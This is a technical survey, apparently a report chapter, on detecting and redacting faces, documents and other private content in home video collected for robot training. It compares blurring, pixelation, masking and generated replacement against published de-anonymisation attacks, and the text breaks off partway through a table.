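Even a low miss rate leaves many visible faces in a large enough dataset. CommonPool is a list of 12.8 billion images on the public web, with their captions, for training AI models. Its makers supply a download program that blurs every face their detector found. They warned in *DataComp* (2023) that the detector could fail and that people might still be identifiable.

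*A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), an audit of the CommonPool dataset, found real faces that the blurring had missed in 59.1% of the 1,445 samples checked. Those samples cannot be typical of the whole dataset, because the audit estimates that 100 to 119 million CommonPool images contain missed faces, which is less than 1% of the total. Most of the missed faces were small, and some belonged to children.

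The auditors also found 142 samples whose text gave somebody's full name along with their religion, race or sexual orientation. Faces appeared in 139 of them, but only 119 had the marks that the download program uses to blur faces. In the other 20, about one in seven, the face stayed visible beside the name.

CommonPool consists of web images, in which faces are mostly easier to detect than in video from a head-worn camera. A face detector could perform worse on a home video collection of the same scale. Home videos would seldom have captions that name people, but a name can be visible on a letter on the table.

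### Separating bystanders from subjects

Google Street View treats everyone as a bystander and blurs every face. But someone photographing a friend at a party wants to keep the friend's face and hide those of strangers in the background, so researchers have tried to build software to tell subjects from bystanders.

In an early attempt from 2020, *Automatically Detecting Bystanders in Photos to Reduce Privacy Risks*, Hasan, Crandall and colleagues defined a subject as somebody who matters to the meaning of a photo, for example because the photographer meant to capture them, and a bystander as anybody else in it. They took 5,000 outlined figures from public photos and asked 387 people to judge whether the figures were subjects or bystanders and to give their reasons. At least three people judged each figure. After discarding figures that were not people and those on which the judgements balanced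 out, the researchers had 2,287 subjects and 1,515 bystanders.

People used two broad cues to tell subjects from bystanders. One was the person's appearance, including whether they were posing, seemed aware of the camera and looked comfortable with it. The other was prominence, such as how large they were and how close to the centre. Software cannot measure willingness to be photographed directly, so Hasan and colleagues estimated this and similar qualities from body position and facial expression. They then trained a second model to separate subjects from bystanders using those estimates.

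This method was right 85% of the time. Classifying people directly from body position and expression was right 76% of the time, and calling everyone a subject would have been right 60% of the time. Accuracy was 93% for people on whom all the raters agreed and 80% where only two-thirds did. Results were similar on 600 photos from another collection. Better software could probably raise these numbers, but it has no correct answer to learn where people disagree about who is a bystander.

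Later systems for headsets and glasses use information that a single photo lacks. *Securing Bystander Privacy in Mixed Reality While Protecting the User Experience* (2023), a review of this work, describes BystandAR, which uses the wearer's gaze and voice to work out who they are interacting with and hides everyone else. Other systems rely on how close a person is to the centre of the image or where they are looking, which the review notes can fail when a bystander is near the centre and looking at the camera. A malicious wearer can defeat BystandAR, for instance by staring at the person they want to record.

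*BLINDSPOT* (2025) avoids the guesswork by letting bystanders signal whether they want their faces blurred. The camera applies their choice before it stores or sends the video. The system has to guard against people who impersonate a bystander to change that choice, and it protects only bystanders who know they can signal.

### Why homes are harder

In a home, the cues that software uses to recognise a bystander are often misleading. For example, a flatmate might walk into the kitchen and ask the wearer where the scissors are. When the wearer turns to answer, the flatmate's face is large, central and looking towards the camera, and the wearer is looking at them and talking to them. By every cue above, the flatmate is a subject, although they never agreed to appear in a training video.

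Hasan and colleagues define bystanders by what the photographer meant to capture, but privacy in training data depends on who agreed to take part. On a busy street, both criteria often identify the same people, because nobody asked the strangers in the background for consent. At home, the wearer may deliberately film their own children without anyone having asked the children.

Familiarity is also not enough to tell bystanders from subjects. *Privacy Intelligence* (2020), a survey of research on photo sharing, describes the difficulty of telling strangers from acquaintances who are willing to have their pictures online. Nearly everyone in a home is an acquaintance, and software cannot detect which of them are willing.

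A developer could ask everyone who consents to register their face, then hide every other face. This would show who has consented much better than gaze or position does. But the developer would have to store sensitive data for recognising each participant's face, and a bystander wrongly matched to a participant would stay visible.

For most robot training, developers can take the simpler approach of blurring every face, as Street View does, without deciding who is a bystander. A robot trained on a video of somebody loading a dishwasher does not need to see anyone's face. Developers can then put their effort into finding the faces that detectors miss.

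Some robots will need to learn from faces, for example to judge whether a person is ready to take a cup. The developer can ask everyone in the room for permission before filming such footage. Greene and colleagues told their participants to get permission from any acquaintances they filmed in private spaces, and gave them a button to pause the camera when somebody did not want to be recorded.

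## Finding documents, screens and other private objects

After a developer has blurred every face in a kitchen video, other private objects may still be visible, such as an envelope, a pill bottle or an open laptop. Software can read the text in the picture and pick out the personal parts, or recognise the objects themselves, and a vision-language model can be asked to list whatever looks private. In published tests, all of these methods do worse than a good face detector.

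### Reading the text

Suppose the envelope carries the words "Maria Lopez, 14 Mill Road". Software that looks for personal text works in four steps:

1. A text detector draws a box around each word.
2. Optical character recognition (OCR) turns the pixels in each box into characters.
3. A classifier labels each word or phrase as a name, an address, a phone number, some other kind of personal data, or harmless text.
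4. The software returns to the boxes of the words it labelled as personal, merges neighbouring ones and passes them to the program that hides them.

The classifier can be a few simple rules. *Connecting Pixels to Privacy and Utility* (Orekondy, Fritz and Schiele, 2018) tested rules that treated a word as a name if it appeared in a list of 241,000 names from the US Census Bureau, as a place if it appeared in a list of 2.8 million places, and as a possible date or phone number if it contained a digit. These rules mark a lot of harmless text, because words like "Rose" are also names and cereal boxes have many digits on them. They scored 4.2 on a scale where 100 means marking every private pixel and nothing else. A neural network that used word order and the image's appearance scored 26.8.

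To estimate how a perfect classifier would score, Orekondy and colleagues gave every word that the text detector had found its correct label. The score was still only 45.0, because the detector had missed some words and some boxes fitted badly. Even a slightly misplaced box lowers the score considerably, since private text covers less than 1% of the picture on average.

Classifiers have improved since then. In *From See to Shield*, Akcay, Rao and colleagues (2025) trained the language model BERT to label text from the same photos. It averaged 80 out of 100 on F1, a score that combines precision and recall. It did worst on birth dates, scoring 11, because it mistook them for ordinary dates. Adding a rule that a date near "born" or "dob" is a birth date raised that score to 45. However, the test included only text that OCR had already extracted, so the scores don't account for anything lost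 in the first two steps.

Lohanimit, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Image Datasets*, tested the whole process on pregnancy ultrasound pictures from a dataset of web images. Many were photos of framed prints or baby shower invitations, which also turn up on fridge doors. The researchers used two free tools, Tesseract for OCR and Microsoft's Presidio for spotting personal data, and had a vision-language model correct the OCR. They checked 200 pictures by hand and found that the software had detected 70% of phone numbers, 67% of locations and 60% of dates, but only 35% of names. It recognised "Chole" as a name, for example, but missed "Jessica". Names are harder to detect because almost any word can be one, whereas phone numbers and dates follow patterns.

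### What goes wrong with a photographed letter

Each step depends on the one before it, and a letter filmed from somebody's forehead can cause trouble at every step.

Photographing a letter from the side squashes the characters and makes the lines slope. Lohanimit and colleagues tried to compensate by enlarging small pictures and reading copies of each one rotated by 5 to 90 degrees. Rotation can straighten a tilted page, but it does not correct perspective distortion.

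Blur from head movement causes OCR errors, which in turn cause classification errors. If OCR reads "Lopez" as "Lopoz", the word no longer matches any list of names. A person looking at the same frame would probably still read the name correctly, so the software's error does not protect the address.

A partial view removes the context that a classifier relies on. If the wearer's thumb covers the street name, the software may detect only "14" and a postcode and not recognise an address, although the postcode could narrow the search to a few dozen homes. Another frame may show the street name without the postcode. Anyone who watches the whole video can combine the street name and postcode, which software cannot do if it processes each frame separately.

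Handwriting and other languages add to the difficulty. *CC-OCR v2* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 vision-language models on several document tasks, including reading and answering questions. The best model, Qwen3.7-Plus, averaged 86 out of 100 on books, 72 on receipts and 69 on handwritten documents. When paper was crumpled or blurred, models left out words or substituted others. Among 32 languages, Arabic caused the most consistent problems, and with some less common scripts the models switched to unrelated English. A household that gets its post in Arabic may therefore be less protected than one that gets it in Swedish, which the leading models read well.

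OCR misses text even on ordinary business pages. *LeakageBench* (Vijaya Kumar, Venkatesh and Yamshchikov, 2026) tested how many names, contact details and reference numbers two OCR programs could recover from 500 pages. Amazon's Textract missed 14.6% of them and Tesseract missed 17.9%.

A developer can avoid reading errors by hiding all text without trying to read it, although any text the detector misses stays visible. Orekondy and colleagues found support for this approach when they asked people whether redacted photos hid the private information and still made sense. Because private text is so small, the software could black out four times as many pixels as necessary with little loss of meaning. On a combined scale for privacy and usefulness, automatic redaction of text scored 0.81, compared with 0.93 for redaction based on hand-drawn outlines. The participants were judging photos for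 social media, but a video of somebody loading a dishwasher would probably also lose little if every label in the kitchen were hidden.

### Recognising the object

When a pill bottle's label faces the wall, software can't read the text and has to recognise the bottle itself. The usual tool is a segmenter, a model that marks an object's exact outline, whereas a detector draws a box around it. The developer chooses a list of private categories, and people outline every example of them in a set of images. The developer then uses these outlines to train a model that already recognises common objects, until it can mark the private categories in new images.

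Much of this research relies on VISPR, a collection of 22,167 public photos, nearly all from Flickr. *Towards a Visual Privacy Advisor* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2017) labelled them with 68 attributes, from hair colour to home address. The labels apply to whole photos, so a model can learn from them that a photo contains a credit card but not where the card is. A year later, the same three researchers released outlines of the private regions in 8,473 of the photos. Drawing the outlines had taken five people about 800 hours.

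Private objects are probably easier to find in VISPR photos than in home footage. In the outlined photos, cards, letters and similar documents are mostly shown close up and fill 45% of the picture on average, whereas a letter on a worktop might fill 1%. VISPR's labellers also discarded poor-quality photos and those containing mainly non-English text. The outlined version has no category for screens.

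VizWiz-Priv, a dataset of photos taken by blind people, comes closer to unintended content. *Are You Comfortable Sharing It?* (2026) notes that these photographers often depend on sighted helpers. *BIV-Priv-Seg* (Tseng, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) reports that private content appeared in more than 10% of over 40,000 photos shared by VizWiz app users. However, the public version of VizWiz-Priv hides the private content, so a model trained on it cannot learn what a bank statement looks like in such a photo.

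Tseng and colleagues addressed this with a dataset that shows the private objects, using only props such as fake medical bills. Its 1,028 photos, taken by 26 blind photographers, cover 16 categories of object, including pill bottles, bank statements and pregnancy tests, but again not screens. Most photos show only one private object, though a real kitchen may contain a dozen.

The best segmenter tested on the outlined VISPR photos in 2018 scored 84 for faces, 76 for passports, 53 for credit cards and 33 for mail. The photos that such models first train on contain many faces and people but little mail.

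Akcay and colleagues trained newer models on the same photos in 2025. Their best system for documents and cards scored 90 for passports, 78 for tickets, 58 for mail and 39 for credit cards. These scores measure how closely the predicted boxes fit the objects and are not comparable with those from 2018. For things without a standard shape, such as faces, signatures and signs of a medical condition, the overlap between the marked and true regions reached 80.7% in the best category. The best model averaged 46.6% and scored 11.1% for medical history.

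Some of the progress does not help with redaction, because it comes from telling apart items that a developer may want to hide regardless of type. Akcay and colleagues raised their average score for documents and cards from 58.8 to 64.5 by reading the text inside each box and correcting its label. Most of the improvement came from similar items that the detector had confused, such as student cards and driving licences.

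Running several models on each image is also slow. The full system took six seconds per photo on a laptop. At that speed, checking every frame of an hour of video at 30 frames a second would take seven and a half days, while checking one frame every four seconds would take an hour and a half.

Screens are probably among the easier private objects to find, even though these datasets leave them out. Laptops, televisions and phones are common in ordinary photo collections, and general-purpose detectors already recognise them. A developer can hide every screen without working out whether it shows anything private. A phone lying flat on a table is harder to detect, because from a low angle it appears only as a thin dark strip.

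### Why training images are scarce

People rarely post pictures of their bank cards, and researchers who obtain such pictures usually cannot publish them. Makers of general image datasets also try to filter out private content.

Finding examples takes a lot of effort, as VISPR shows. Orekondy and colleagues first labelled 10,000 random photos, then added more for the rare attributes, but 37 attributes still had fewer than 40 images each. They searched Flickr by keyword for more and took 50 pictures of credit cards from Twitter. They gave up on some attributes, such as insurance details, partly because they could not find enough pictures.

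This shortage makes models worse at finding rare categories. One segmenter that Akcay and colleagues tested scored 79 for faces but zero for medical history and other rare categories. The categories with the fewest public examples are often the ones people most want to hide, so a model can have a good average score and still fail on the most sensitive content.

Props get around the legal problem, but imperfectly, because a picture of a prop such as a fake bill can also capture the photographer's own personal information. The photographers who worked with props took 1,176 pictures, and Tseng and colleagues removed 148 of them, about one in eight, when they screened the set for such information.

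Props can also make a detector look better than it is. A model that had seen ten examples of each category scored 44 on the props and 29 on ordinary objects photographed by blind people. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the props were easier to detect because they often carried text and filled more of the picture. Among the props, the model scored 63 for the largest third and 30 for the smallest. In home video, where nobody is aiming the camera at private objects, scores are likely to be closer to 30 than to 63.

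Using only a few props creates another risk. If the same fake bill appears in both the training and the test photos, a model can score well just by learning to recognize that bill. Akcay and colleagues suggest adding variety with computer-generated images, but they did not test the idea.

### Asking a vision-language model

Because a vision-language model is not limited to trained categories, it may detect things that nobody put on a list, such as a hospital wristband or a school timetable. *Unsafe2Safe* (2026) describes a system that replaces private content with generated images. Its prompt instructs the model to flag any photo containing private content, even if that content is only partly visible or ambiguous. The model then lists up to ten risky elements with a reason for each, although a cluttered worktop could easily contain more.

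Finding private objects depends largely on whether a model labels the same things private as the people in the home would. Tseng and colleagues tested this in 2024 with two systems. One combined Grounding DINO, the detector that takes typed prompts, with a segmenter. The other was GLaMM, a conversational model.

| Prompt | Grounding DINO's recall | GLaMM's recall |
|---|---|---|
| The name of the category, such as "pill bottle" | 69.6% | 55.9% |
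| "Private object" | 31.4% | 7.8% |
| "Private object", with a list of what counts | not tested | 14.8% |

When the prompt named a category, both systems also reported finding a private object in every photo, including the nearly one in five that contained none.

These models are now old, and newer ones are probably better at judging what is private, but they can still be poor at locating it. All 17 models in the test by Peng and colleagues scored higher for reading text than for locating content in a document. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 94 for reading and 37 for locating, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83 and 3. Qwen3.7-Plus had the highest score for locating, at 70. Some of the lowest scores may exaggerate the problem, because models sometimes identified the right region but gave its coordinates on the wrong scale, which a developer could correct.

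A model that can name a private object but not locate it can still be used to discard whole frames or segments, as in HubEgo-100K's pipeline. A developer who wants to keep the frame could have a vision-language model name the objects, then pass the names to a detector. This might work, since Grounding DINO did more than twice as well in the table when given a specific name as when given "private object".

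### When one missed field exposes the page

Suppose a bank letter contains ten private fields, such as a name, an address and an account number, and the software finds each with a probability of 0.95, independently of the others. The chance that it finds all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so about four letters in ten would still show something private. To find every field in 95% of such letters, the software would have to find each field about 99.5% of the time. If misses cluster, as they do with faces, fewer letters would show private information, but those letters would show more of it on average.

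LeakageBench measures this kind of failure, counting a page as leaking if a system misses even one identifier. Vijaya Kumar and colleagues marked 11,954 identifiers on the 500 pages, an average of 24 per page. They classed about nine per page as critical, meaning names, contact details, or numbers that a company's records link to a person, such as customer and invoice numbers. The rest were mostly dates and the names of organisations.

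They compared 14 systems. Some read the page with OCR first, and others were vision-language models that worked directly from the image. A detection counted only if it had the right label and its box overlapped the true one by at least 75% in the main results, or 50% in a second set. As in the RoboCap-10k test, they measured overlap as the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. The table gives the share of pages on which each selected system missed at least one critical identifier.

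| System | Method | Pages leaking, 75% overlap | Pages leaking, 50% overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Presidio | OCR first | 99.0% | 96.4% |
| Google DLP | OCR first | 100% | 97.6% |
| Amazon Comprehend | OCR first | 96.8% | 90.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Image only | 99.8% | 97.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | Image only | 99.0% | 90.7% |
| GPT-5.5 with a tool for cropping and zooming | Image only | 96.8% | 77.5% |

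Every system failed on nearly every page by the main measure. Few of these failures were due only to wrong labels, which would not matter for redaction. When Vijaya Kumar and colleagues ignored labels, 94.5% to 100% of pages still leaked private information.

The overlap rule explains more. Suppose a name is 100 pixels wide and 20 high. A box that covers it with a three-pixel margin on each side has an overlap of only 73%, so the test counts a fully hidden name as a leak, but a box that leaves the last quarter of the name uncovered has an overlap of 75% and passes. The test therefore measures how tightly a system draws its boxes as well as whether it finds the text.

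When labels are ignored, GPT-5.5 with the zooming tool failed on 2,549 of the 4,315 critical identifiers, but it placed no box at all on only about 23 of them. In nearly every other case, a box touched the identifier without matching it closely enough. Wider boxes would hide many of these identifiers, but also some harmless text nearby. Amazon Comprehend failed on a similar number, but OCR could not read about a fifth of those, and the service put no box on nearly another quarter. GPT-5.5's errors therefore look much easier to fix.

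LeakageBench consists of business documents, and nearly half its pages are invoices. It excludes medical, multilingual and heavily handwritten material. A letter filmed in a kitchen usually has fewer identifiers than an invoice, which improves the chance of a clean page, but it is also smaller in the picture and often blurred or at an angle. The 97% figure therefore can't be used to predict results for home video.

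In images captured at home, software can also cover the whole document, a simpler approach that offices often cannot use. A company that redacts an invoice usually needs the rest of the page to stay readable, but training a robot to wipe a worktop does not require any of the letter lying on it. If a detector finds the letter 95% of the time, covering the whole sheet hides all ten fields 95% of the time instead of 60%. This works less well when the wearer picks up the letter, because a box around the sheet then also covers the fingers.

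## Blurring, masking and replacing what is found

Once a detector draws a box around a face or a letter, the software has to change the pixels inside the box. Blurring is the most popular way to do this and looks the least jarring, but it leaves the most information in the picture.

### Five operations

Each of the five common operations keeps the pixels outside the box and computes new values for those inside.

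- Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it (a convolution with a Gaussian kernel). A neighbour at distance d gets a weight proportional to exp(−d² / 2σ²), so a larger σ (sigma) spreads the average wider: new pixel = sum of (weight × old pixel).
- Pixelation divides the region into square blocks, b pixels on a side, and gives every pixel the average of its block: new pixel = (sum of the old pixels in the block) / b².
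- Solid masking paints the region in one fixed colour: new pixel = constant.
- Inpainting fills the region from its surroundings, for example by continuing the grain of a worktop where a letter lay: new pixel = f(pixels outside the region).
- Generated replacement paints in something new of the same kind, such as an invented face: new pixel = g(pixels outside the region, hints about the old content). A hint might be the direction of the head.

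Solid masking and inpainting replace pixels with values that do not depend on the original ones. A face under a solid mask cannot be recovered from the masked pixels, so *PRIVATEEDIT* (2026), a system for editing photos of people, treats masking as the upper limit on how well a face can be hidden. The mask still shows where the private content was and how big it was. Blurring, masking or replacing part of a picture does not remove clues elsewhere in it.

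### Why blur and pixelation can fail

Blurring spreads information out without destroying much of it. A Gaussian blur calculated with full precision never gives two different pictures the same result, so software can work backwards from a blurred picture to the original. Real image programs round their results, which loses some detail but often leaves enough for a good approximation of the original.

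Pixelation destroys information. A face 64 pixels wide and 64 high has 4,096 pixels, and pixelating it in blocks of 8 by 8 pixels leaves only 64 averages. Many different faces would produce the same averages, so nobody can calculate from them which face was in the picture.

An attacker who already has a list of candidates can identify a pixelated face without recovering the original image, by pixelating a photo of each candidate in the same way and looking for the closest match. Picking one person out of 1,000 takes only about 10 bits of information, and 64 block averages hold far more than that, even though changes in lighting and expression make some of it useless. For a home video, the list may contain only a few relatives, flatmates and regular visitors.

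*FairDeFace* (2025), a toolkit for testing methods of hiding faces, includes a stronger version of this attack. The attacker applies the same operation to many photos of the candidates, then trains a classifier to recognise each person from their blurred or pixelated face, without restoring a clear picture.

### The attacks of 2016

Two studies from 2016 showed how well matching can work. In *On the (In)effectiveness of Mosaicing and Blurring as Tools for Document Redaction*, Hill, Zhou and colleagues (2016) used a hidden Markov model, a statistical method then common in speech recognition, to recover pixelated text. The model learned how fragments of letters look after pixelation and which letters tend to follow each other in English. When the blocks were as large as the font size, it recovered sentences with scores of 91 to 96 out of 100, where 100 means no wrong characters. People can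 easily read text that scores above 70.

The attack required the font, its size, the block size and the position of the blocks relative to the text. An error of even one pixel in that position quickly lowered the score. These conditions are easy to meet in a screenshot but hard for a letter filmed at an angle, so the scores probably overstate the danger to mail on a kitchen table. Hill and colleagues still recommended solid bars for any text that matters. A bar still reveals the length of the text it covers, and they describe how researchers in 2004 used font measurements to pick a hidden phrase from a short list.

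McPherson, Shokri and Shmatikov (2016), in *Defeating Image Obfuscation with Deep Learning*, trained neural networks on obscured photos of known people's faces, then tested them on other photos of the same people.

| Test | Correct on clear faces | Correct on obscured faces | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 people, pixelated to about 42 averages | 95% | 96% | 2.5% |
| 40 people, blurred by YouTube | 95% | 58% | 2.5% |
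| 530 celebrities, pixelated to 196 averages | 75% | 58% | 0.2% |

The researchers could not identify the YouTube-blurred faces by eye, so a blur that looks safe may not be. But every face in these tests belonged to someone on the candidate list, and the photos were close-ups. A visitor filmed from across a room, or anyone whose photos the attacker does not have, would be harder to match.

### Restoring and recognising blurred content today

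*Privacy Blur* (Mahloujifar, Kokhlikyan and colleagues, 2025), from Meta's research laboratory, describes the most detailed recent attack on blur. The attack starts with random noise, blurs it with the same program that blurred the published picture, and compares the result with that picture. It then adjusts the noise to reduce the difference and repeats the process 5,000 times. The attack had to imitate each blurring program exactly, including its rounding and how it handles the edges of the picture.

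The researchers counted how many characters a program read correctly in images of handwritten digits, house numbers and licence plates, before and after restoration. They did not measure how many people could be identified from the restored faces, because that would have violated the privacy of real people.

| What they hid | Operation | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | Narrower blur | 57% | 84% |
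| House numbers | Wider blur | 30% | 55% |
| House numbers | Pixelation, 16 averages | 26% | 26% |
| Licence plates | Narrower blur | 35% | 88% |
| Licence plates | Wider blur | 26% | 60% |
| Licence plates | Pixelation, 16 averages | 25% | 25% |

Restoration undid much of the blur but had no effect on the pixelation. The plate reader scored 22% even on plates reduced to a single colour, so 25% is close to guessing. The attack assumes that the attacker knows the program, its settings and the exact outline of the blurred region. This can be realistic, because some research groups publish their redaction code with their datasets.

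Pixelation did worse against a classifier trained on pixelated examples. When each picture was reduced to 16 averaged blocks, the classifier read 84% of the handwritten digits and 55% of the house numbers. With a single block, it read about 20% of each. Pixelation therefore protects private content only if the blocks are so large that they nearly form a solid mask.

How well blurring hides a face depends largely on the width of the blur (σ). Buettner, Azer and Flohr (2026), in *Training-Free Anonymization of Driving Data with Promptable Segmentation*, blurred heads in two sets of street footage and used a face recognition model to match each one to a gallery of the original faces. With a light blur, where σ was 4% of the width of the face picture, the model picked the right original for 50% of faces in one set and 57% in the other. With a heavy blur, where σ was 30% of the longer side of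 the head region, it did so for 4.0% and 3.3%. More than half of the faces in that 3.3% were ones the software had failed to blur at all.

The attacker in this test had the original frames, which an outsider seldom has and which made the attack easier, but the recognition model had never been trained on blurred faces, which made it harder. Buettner and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test learned deblurring, so a determined attacker might do better than 4%. *Identity-Decoupled Anonymization for Visual Evidence in Multi-modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports identification rates above 29% both for Gaussian blur and for pixelation with added random noise. The settings seem to matter more than which operation is used.

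Hughes and colleagues nevertheless describe the face blur in RoboCap-10k as "irreversible", because they re-encoded the released videos from the blurred frames and do not distribute the originals. This prevents anyone from downloading the clear video, but leaves open whether someone could recover or match a face from the blurred pixels.

Video compression probably makes exact restoration harder, since it discards small differences between pixels. It is less of an obstacle to matching a blurred face to a known person. McPherson and colleagues recognised blurred faces that had been through YouTube's compression, and the dataset's six cameras may give an attacker many blurred views of the same face to combine. If the blur is wide, it would be fair to call it "hard to reverse", but the evidence does not support calling it "irreversible".

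### Generated faces

A generated face shows a person who does not exist, but it can still carry information about the real face if the generator received any. Todt, Hanisch and Strufe (2022), in *Fantômas*, tested 15 methods of anonymising faces and found that 11 were at least partly reversible. A few newer methods are reversible by design. *Secure and reversible face anonymization with diffusion models* (2025) describes one that lets an authorised user recover the original face, which makes it unsuitable for a developer who wants to remove the face permanently.

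Buettner and colleagues compared two generators on their street footage. Their own generator replaces the whole head, starting from a heavily blurred version and using the estimated pose as a guide. The recognition model matched 6.2% and 6.4% of those heads to the originals, slightly more than with heavy blur. With an earlier generator called LDFA, it matched 65% and 79%. LDFA's detector missed some faces, but the rates were still 58% and 76% for the faces LDFA replaced. Starting LDFA from pure noise barely lowered the rates, so the recognition model may have relied on hair and other details around the edge of the face that LDFA left in place.

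Other generators do much better in their designers' tests. *NullFace* (2025) reports that recognition software identified about 0.1% of its generated faces, and under 0.4% after a simple attempt to reverse the process without the generator's settings.

Such figures are hard to compare. *How Private is Private?* (Wei, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed more than 100 papers on hiding faces and counted over 60 datasets and 20 measures of success. It also found that Chameleon, a method that leaves faces visibly noisy, preserves the faint changes in skin colour from which software can estimate a person's heart rate. The review counts this as a benefit because some applications need the signal, but in a home video the signal would be health data about a visitor.

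### Unsafe2Safe, step by step

*Unsafe2Safe* extends generated replacement from faces to anything private in a picture. Suppose a photo shows a woman at a kitchen table with an envelope addressed to Maria Lopez. The system handles it as follows:

1. A vision-language model checks the photo against a list of privacy criteria and flags it.
2. The same model writes two captions. The private caption describes everything, including the woman's appearance and the name on the envelope. The public caption might be "a person at a kitchen table with an envelope".
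3. A language model invents harmless details that fit the public caption and turns them into an editing instruction, such as making the person a young man with short hair and the envelope blank.
4. An image generator edits the photo. The instruction tells it what to change, and the public caption can help it keep the table, the room and the task.
5. A check compares the edited photo with the public caption. When the researchers prepared examples for training their own editor, they discarded 7% of the edits because the scene no longer fitted the caption well enough.

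The last step checks only whether the scene is still intact, so a developer would need a separate test to check whether the name on the envelope is gone.

The flagging step found 97.5% of the private photos in VISPR but also flagged many harmless ones. The one in 40 private photos that it missed would go into the training set unedited. Recall was lower for individual kinds of content, at 85% for faces and 89% for signs of a health condition, such as medicine or an injury.

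The test most similar to a home setting used photos of indoor scenes from MIT Indoor67. Dinh and Jin, who built the system, compared it with two generators that replace only people. Similarity runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means the photo is unchanged. Accuracy is the share of scenes that a model recognised after training on the edited photos.

| Training photos | Face similarity | Text similarity | Privacy score (0–100) | Accuracy |
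|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.8 | 83.9% |
| Unsafe2Safe, instruction only | 0.21 | 0.24 | 21.4 | 77.1% |
| Unsafe2Safe, instruction and public caption | 0.23 | 0.21 | 14.9 | 80.7% |
| DeepPrivacy2 | 0.35 | 0.87 | 0.8 | 84.0% |
| FaceAnon | 0.50 | 0.77 | 1.2 | 84.0% |

The system's main advantage is the large drop in text similarity, since the other two leave most letters and screens readable. The privacy score, another vision-language model's rating of how well each edit resolved the privacy problems, is less reassuring. Even the best version scored only 21 out of 100, and the best score on everyday photos from the COCO collection was 37.

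The editor also changes things that nobody asked it to protect. In a collection of object photos, the share of people whom a model labelled as white fell from 80% to 46% or 38%, depending on the prompt. The researchers count this variety as a gain in privacy, but the percentages imply that the model assigned at least 124 race labels in the edited photos, compared with 71 in the originals, so the editor may have added people who were not there.

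Editing flagged photos was still much better than discarding them. A model trained only on the unflagged indoor photos recognised 51% of scenes, partly because it had 1,605 photos instead of 3,991. A company that receives thousands of hours of home video loses less by discarding some of it.

### What redaction costs the trained model

Researchers first studied this question with ImageNet, a large collection of photos labelled by their main object. In 2022, Kaiyu Yang and colleagues showed that models could still learn well from ImageNet after its faces were blurred. Mahloujifar and colleagues repeated the test with several ways of hiding faces. Their model recognised 75.9% of objects after training on the original photos, 75.0% with blurred faces, 75.1% with black squares over the faces and 75.4% with each face reduced to a single colour.

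Differences this small could be partly chance. They aren't a reason to prefer blur, although Mahloujifar and colleagues describe it as the most useful operation overall. Its advantage appeared when a model had to work out the position of people's bodies, where the score fell from 63.5 to 61.7 with blurred faces and to 61.0 with black squares.

Images become less useful as the software changes more of the picture. *Evaluating the Impact of Data Anonymization on Image Retrieval* (2026) summarizes earlier experiments in which hiding faces made little difference where faces were small, but did noticeable damage in the COCO dataset, where they are larger. Hiding whole bodies did severe damage with every method, though replacing people with synthetic ones did less harm than blurring or masking them.

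Synthetic faces help most when a model has to estimate where someone is looking. Buettner and colleagues ran a body-position model on their original and redacted street footage and scored how closely the results agreed. The score was 54 out of 100 with blurred heads and 80 with generated ones. For the points on the head alone, it was 22 with blurring and 70 with generated heads. The test used a model that was already trained, so it does not show how much performance a model would lose by training on redacted images.

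The most relevant evidence for housework robots comes from *HABIT* (2026), a dataset of robots working alongside people. *HABIT* reports results for two versions of the robot model π0.5, one trained on original footage and the other on the same footage with faces blurred. Each version was tested in 20 trials of each of six tasks, including serving at a table and putting food away. The robot succeeded in 91 of 120 trials after training on the original footage and 95 of 120 after training on the blurred footage, with a difference of no more than one success on any task.

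With so few trials, the test could have missed a small loss, but a large one is unlikely. The robots seem to have relied on people's posture and arm movements, which face blurring leaves visible. The test involved blurring only faces, and hiding something that a person is holding could cause a larger loss.

Generated replacement is also slow. Buettner and colleagues needed about seven seconds per frame on a powerful graphics card, so an hour of video at 30 frames a second would take nearly nine days. It can also replace the wrong things. *Generative Video Anonymization* (2026) shows examples from a Vienna museum in which software altered figures in paintings along with the visitors. In a home, however, altering the people in a framed family photo would usually be welcome.

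For most letters, cards and screens in home video, a solid mask seems best because it removes the private content completely. It also seems best for faces, unless the robot has to learn from where people look. In that case, a generated head is worth the extra effort, provided the developer has tested how often recognition software can still identify the person.

| Operation | Resistance to recovery | Damage to training value | New errors |
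|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur | Weak if narrow; a wide blur defeats ordinary face recognition but perhaps not a model trained on blurred faces | Small for recognising objects and in one robot test; large for reading head position | Can smear nearby hands |
| Pixelation | Hard to reverse, but open to matching against a short list unless the blocks are very large | About the same as blur | Adds artificial edges |
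| Solid masking | Complete inside the mask | Small if the region is small; slightly worse than blur for body position | Adds a shape that a model might learn as part of the scene; can cover fingers |
| Inpainting | Complete if the fill uses only the surroundings | Probably small for things the task does not involve | Can erase an object that someone is holding |
| Generated replacement | From strong to very weak, depending on the hints and on how much of the head it replaces | Lowest for body and head position; a few points for indoor scenes when it edits the whole picture | Can invent people or objects, or change a face from frame to frame |

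## What rooms and context reveal after redaction

Suppose solid masks cover the child, the envelope, the calendar and the laptop screen in the kitchen frame, and nobody can recover what was under them. The frame still shows the wearer's hands, a wall of green tiles, a high chair, a stairlift in the hallway and a church tower outside the window. A neighbour might recognise the house, and anyone could guess that a baby lives there with somebody who has trouble on stairs.

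Re-identification means working out which person or place a supposedly anonymous image shows. It usually requires extra material, such as another video of the same person or an estate agent's photos of the house. The guess about the stairlift requires no extra material, and a company that knows which customer uploaded the frame can add that guess to the customer's record straight away.

### The person wearing the camera

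Blurring faces does little to protect the person wearing a camera, whose face is rarely in the picture. *EgoPrivacy* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested how much the rest of the video reveals about the wearer. It used 5,625 clips from a collection filmed in 131 places, and 4,000 clips of everyday activities that 112 people recorded in their own homes. In the main test, a model received one clip and had to find another by the same wearer. In other tests, it had to find a second camera's video of the wearer, or another clip from the same place.

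The researchers tested the models as downloaded, then again after training them on labelled clips from the first collection. None of the models was trained on the home footage. The table shows the best result in each case.

| What the model had to find | Random guess | As downloaded | After training | After training, home footage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
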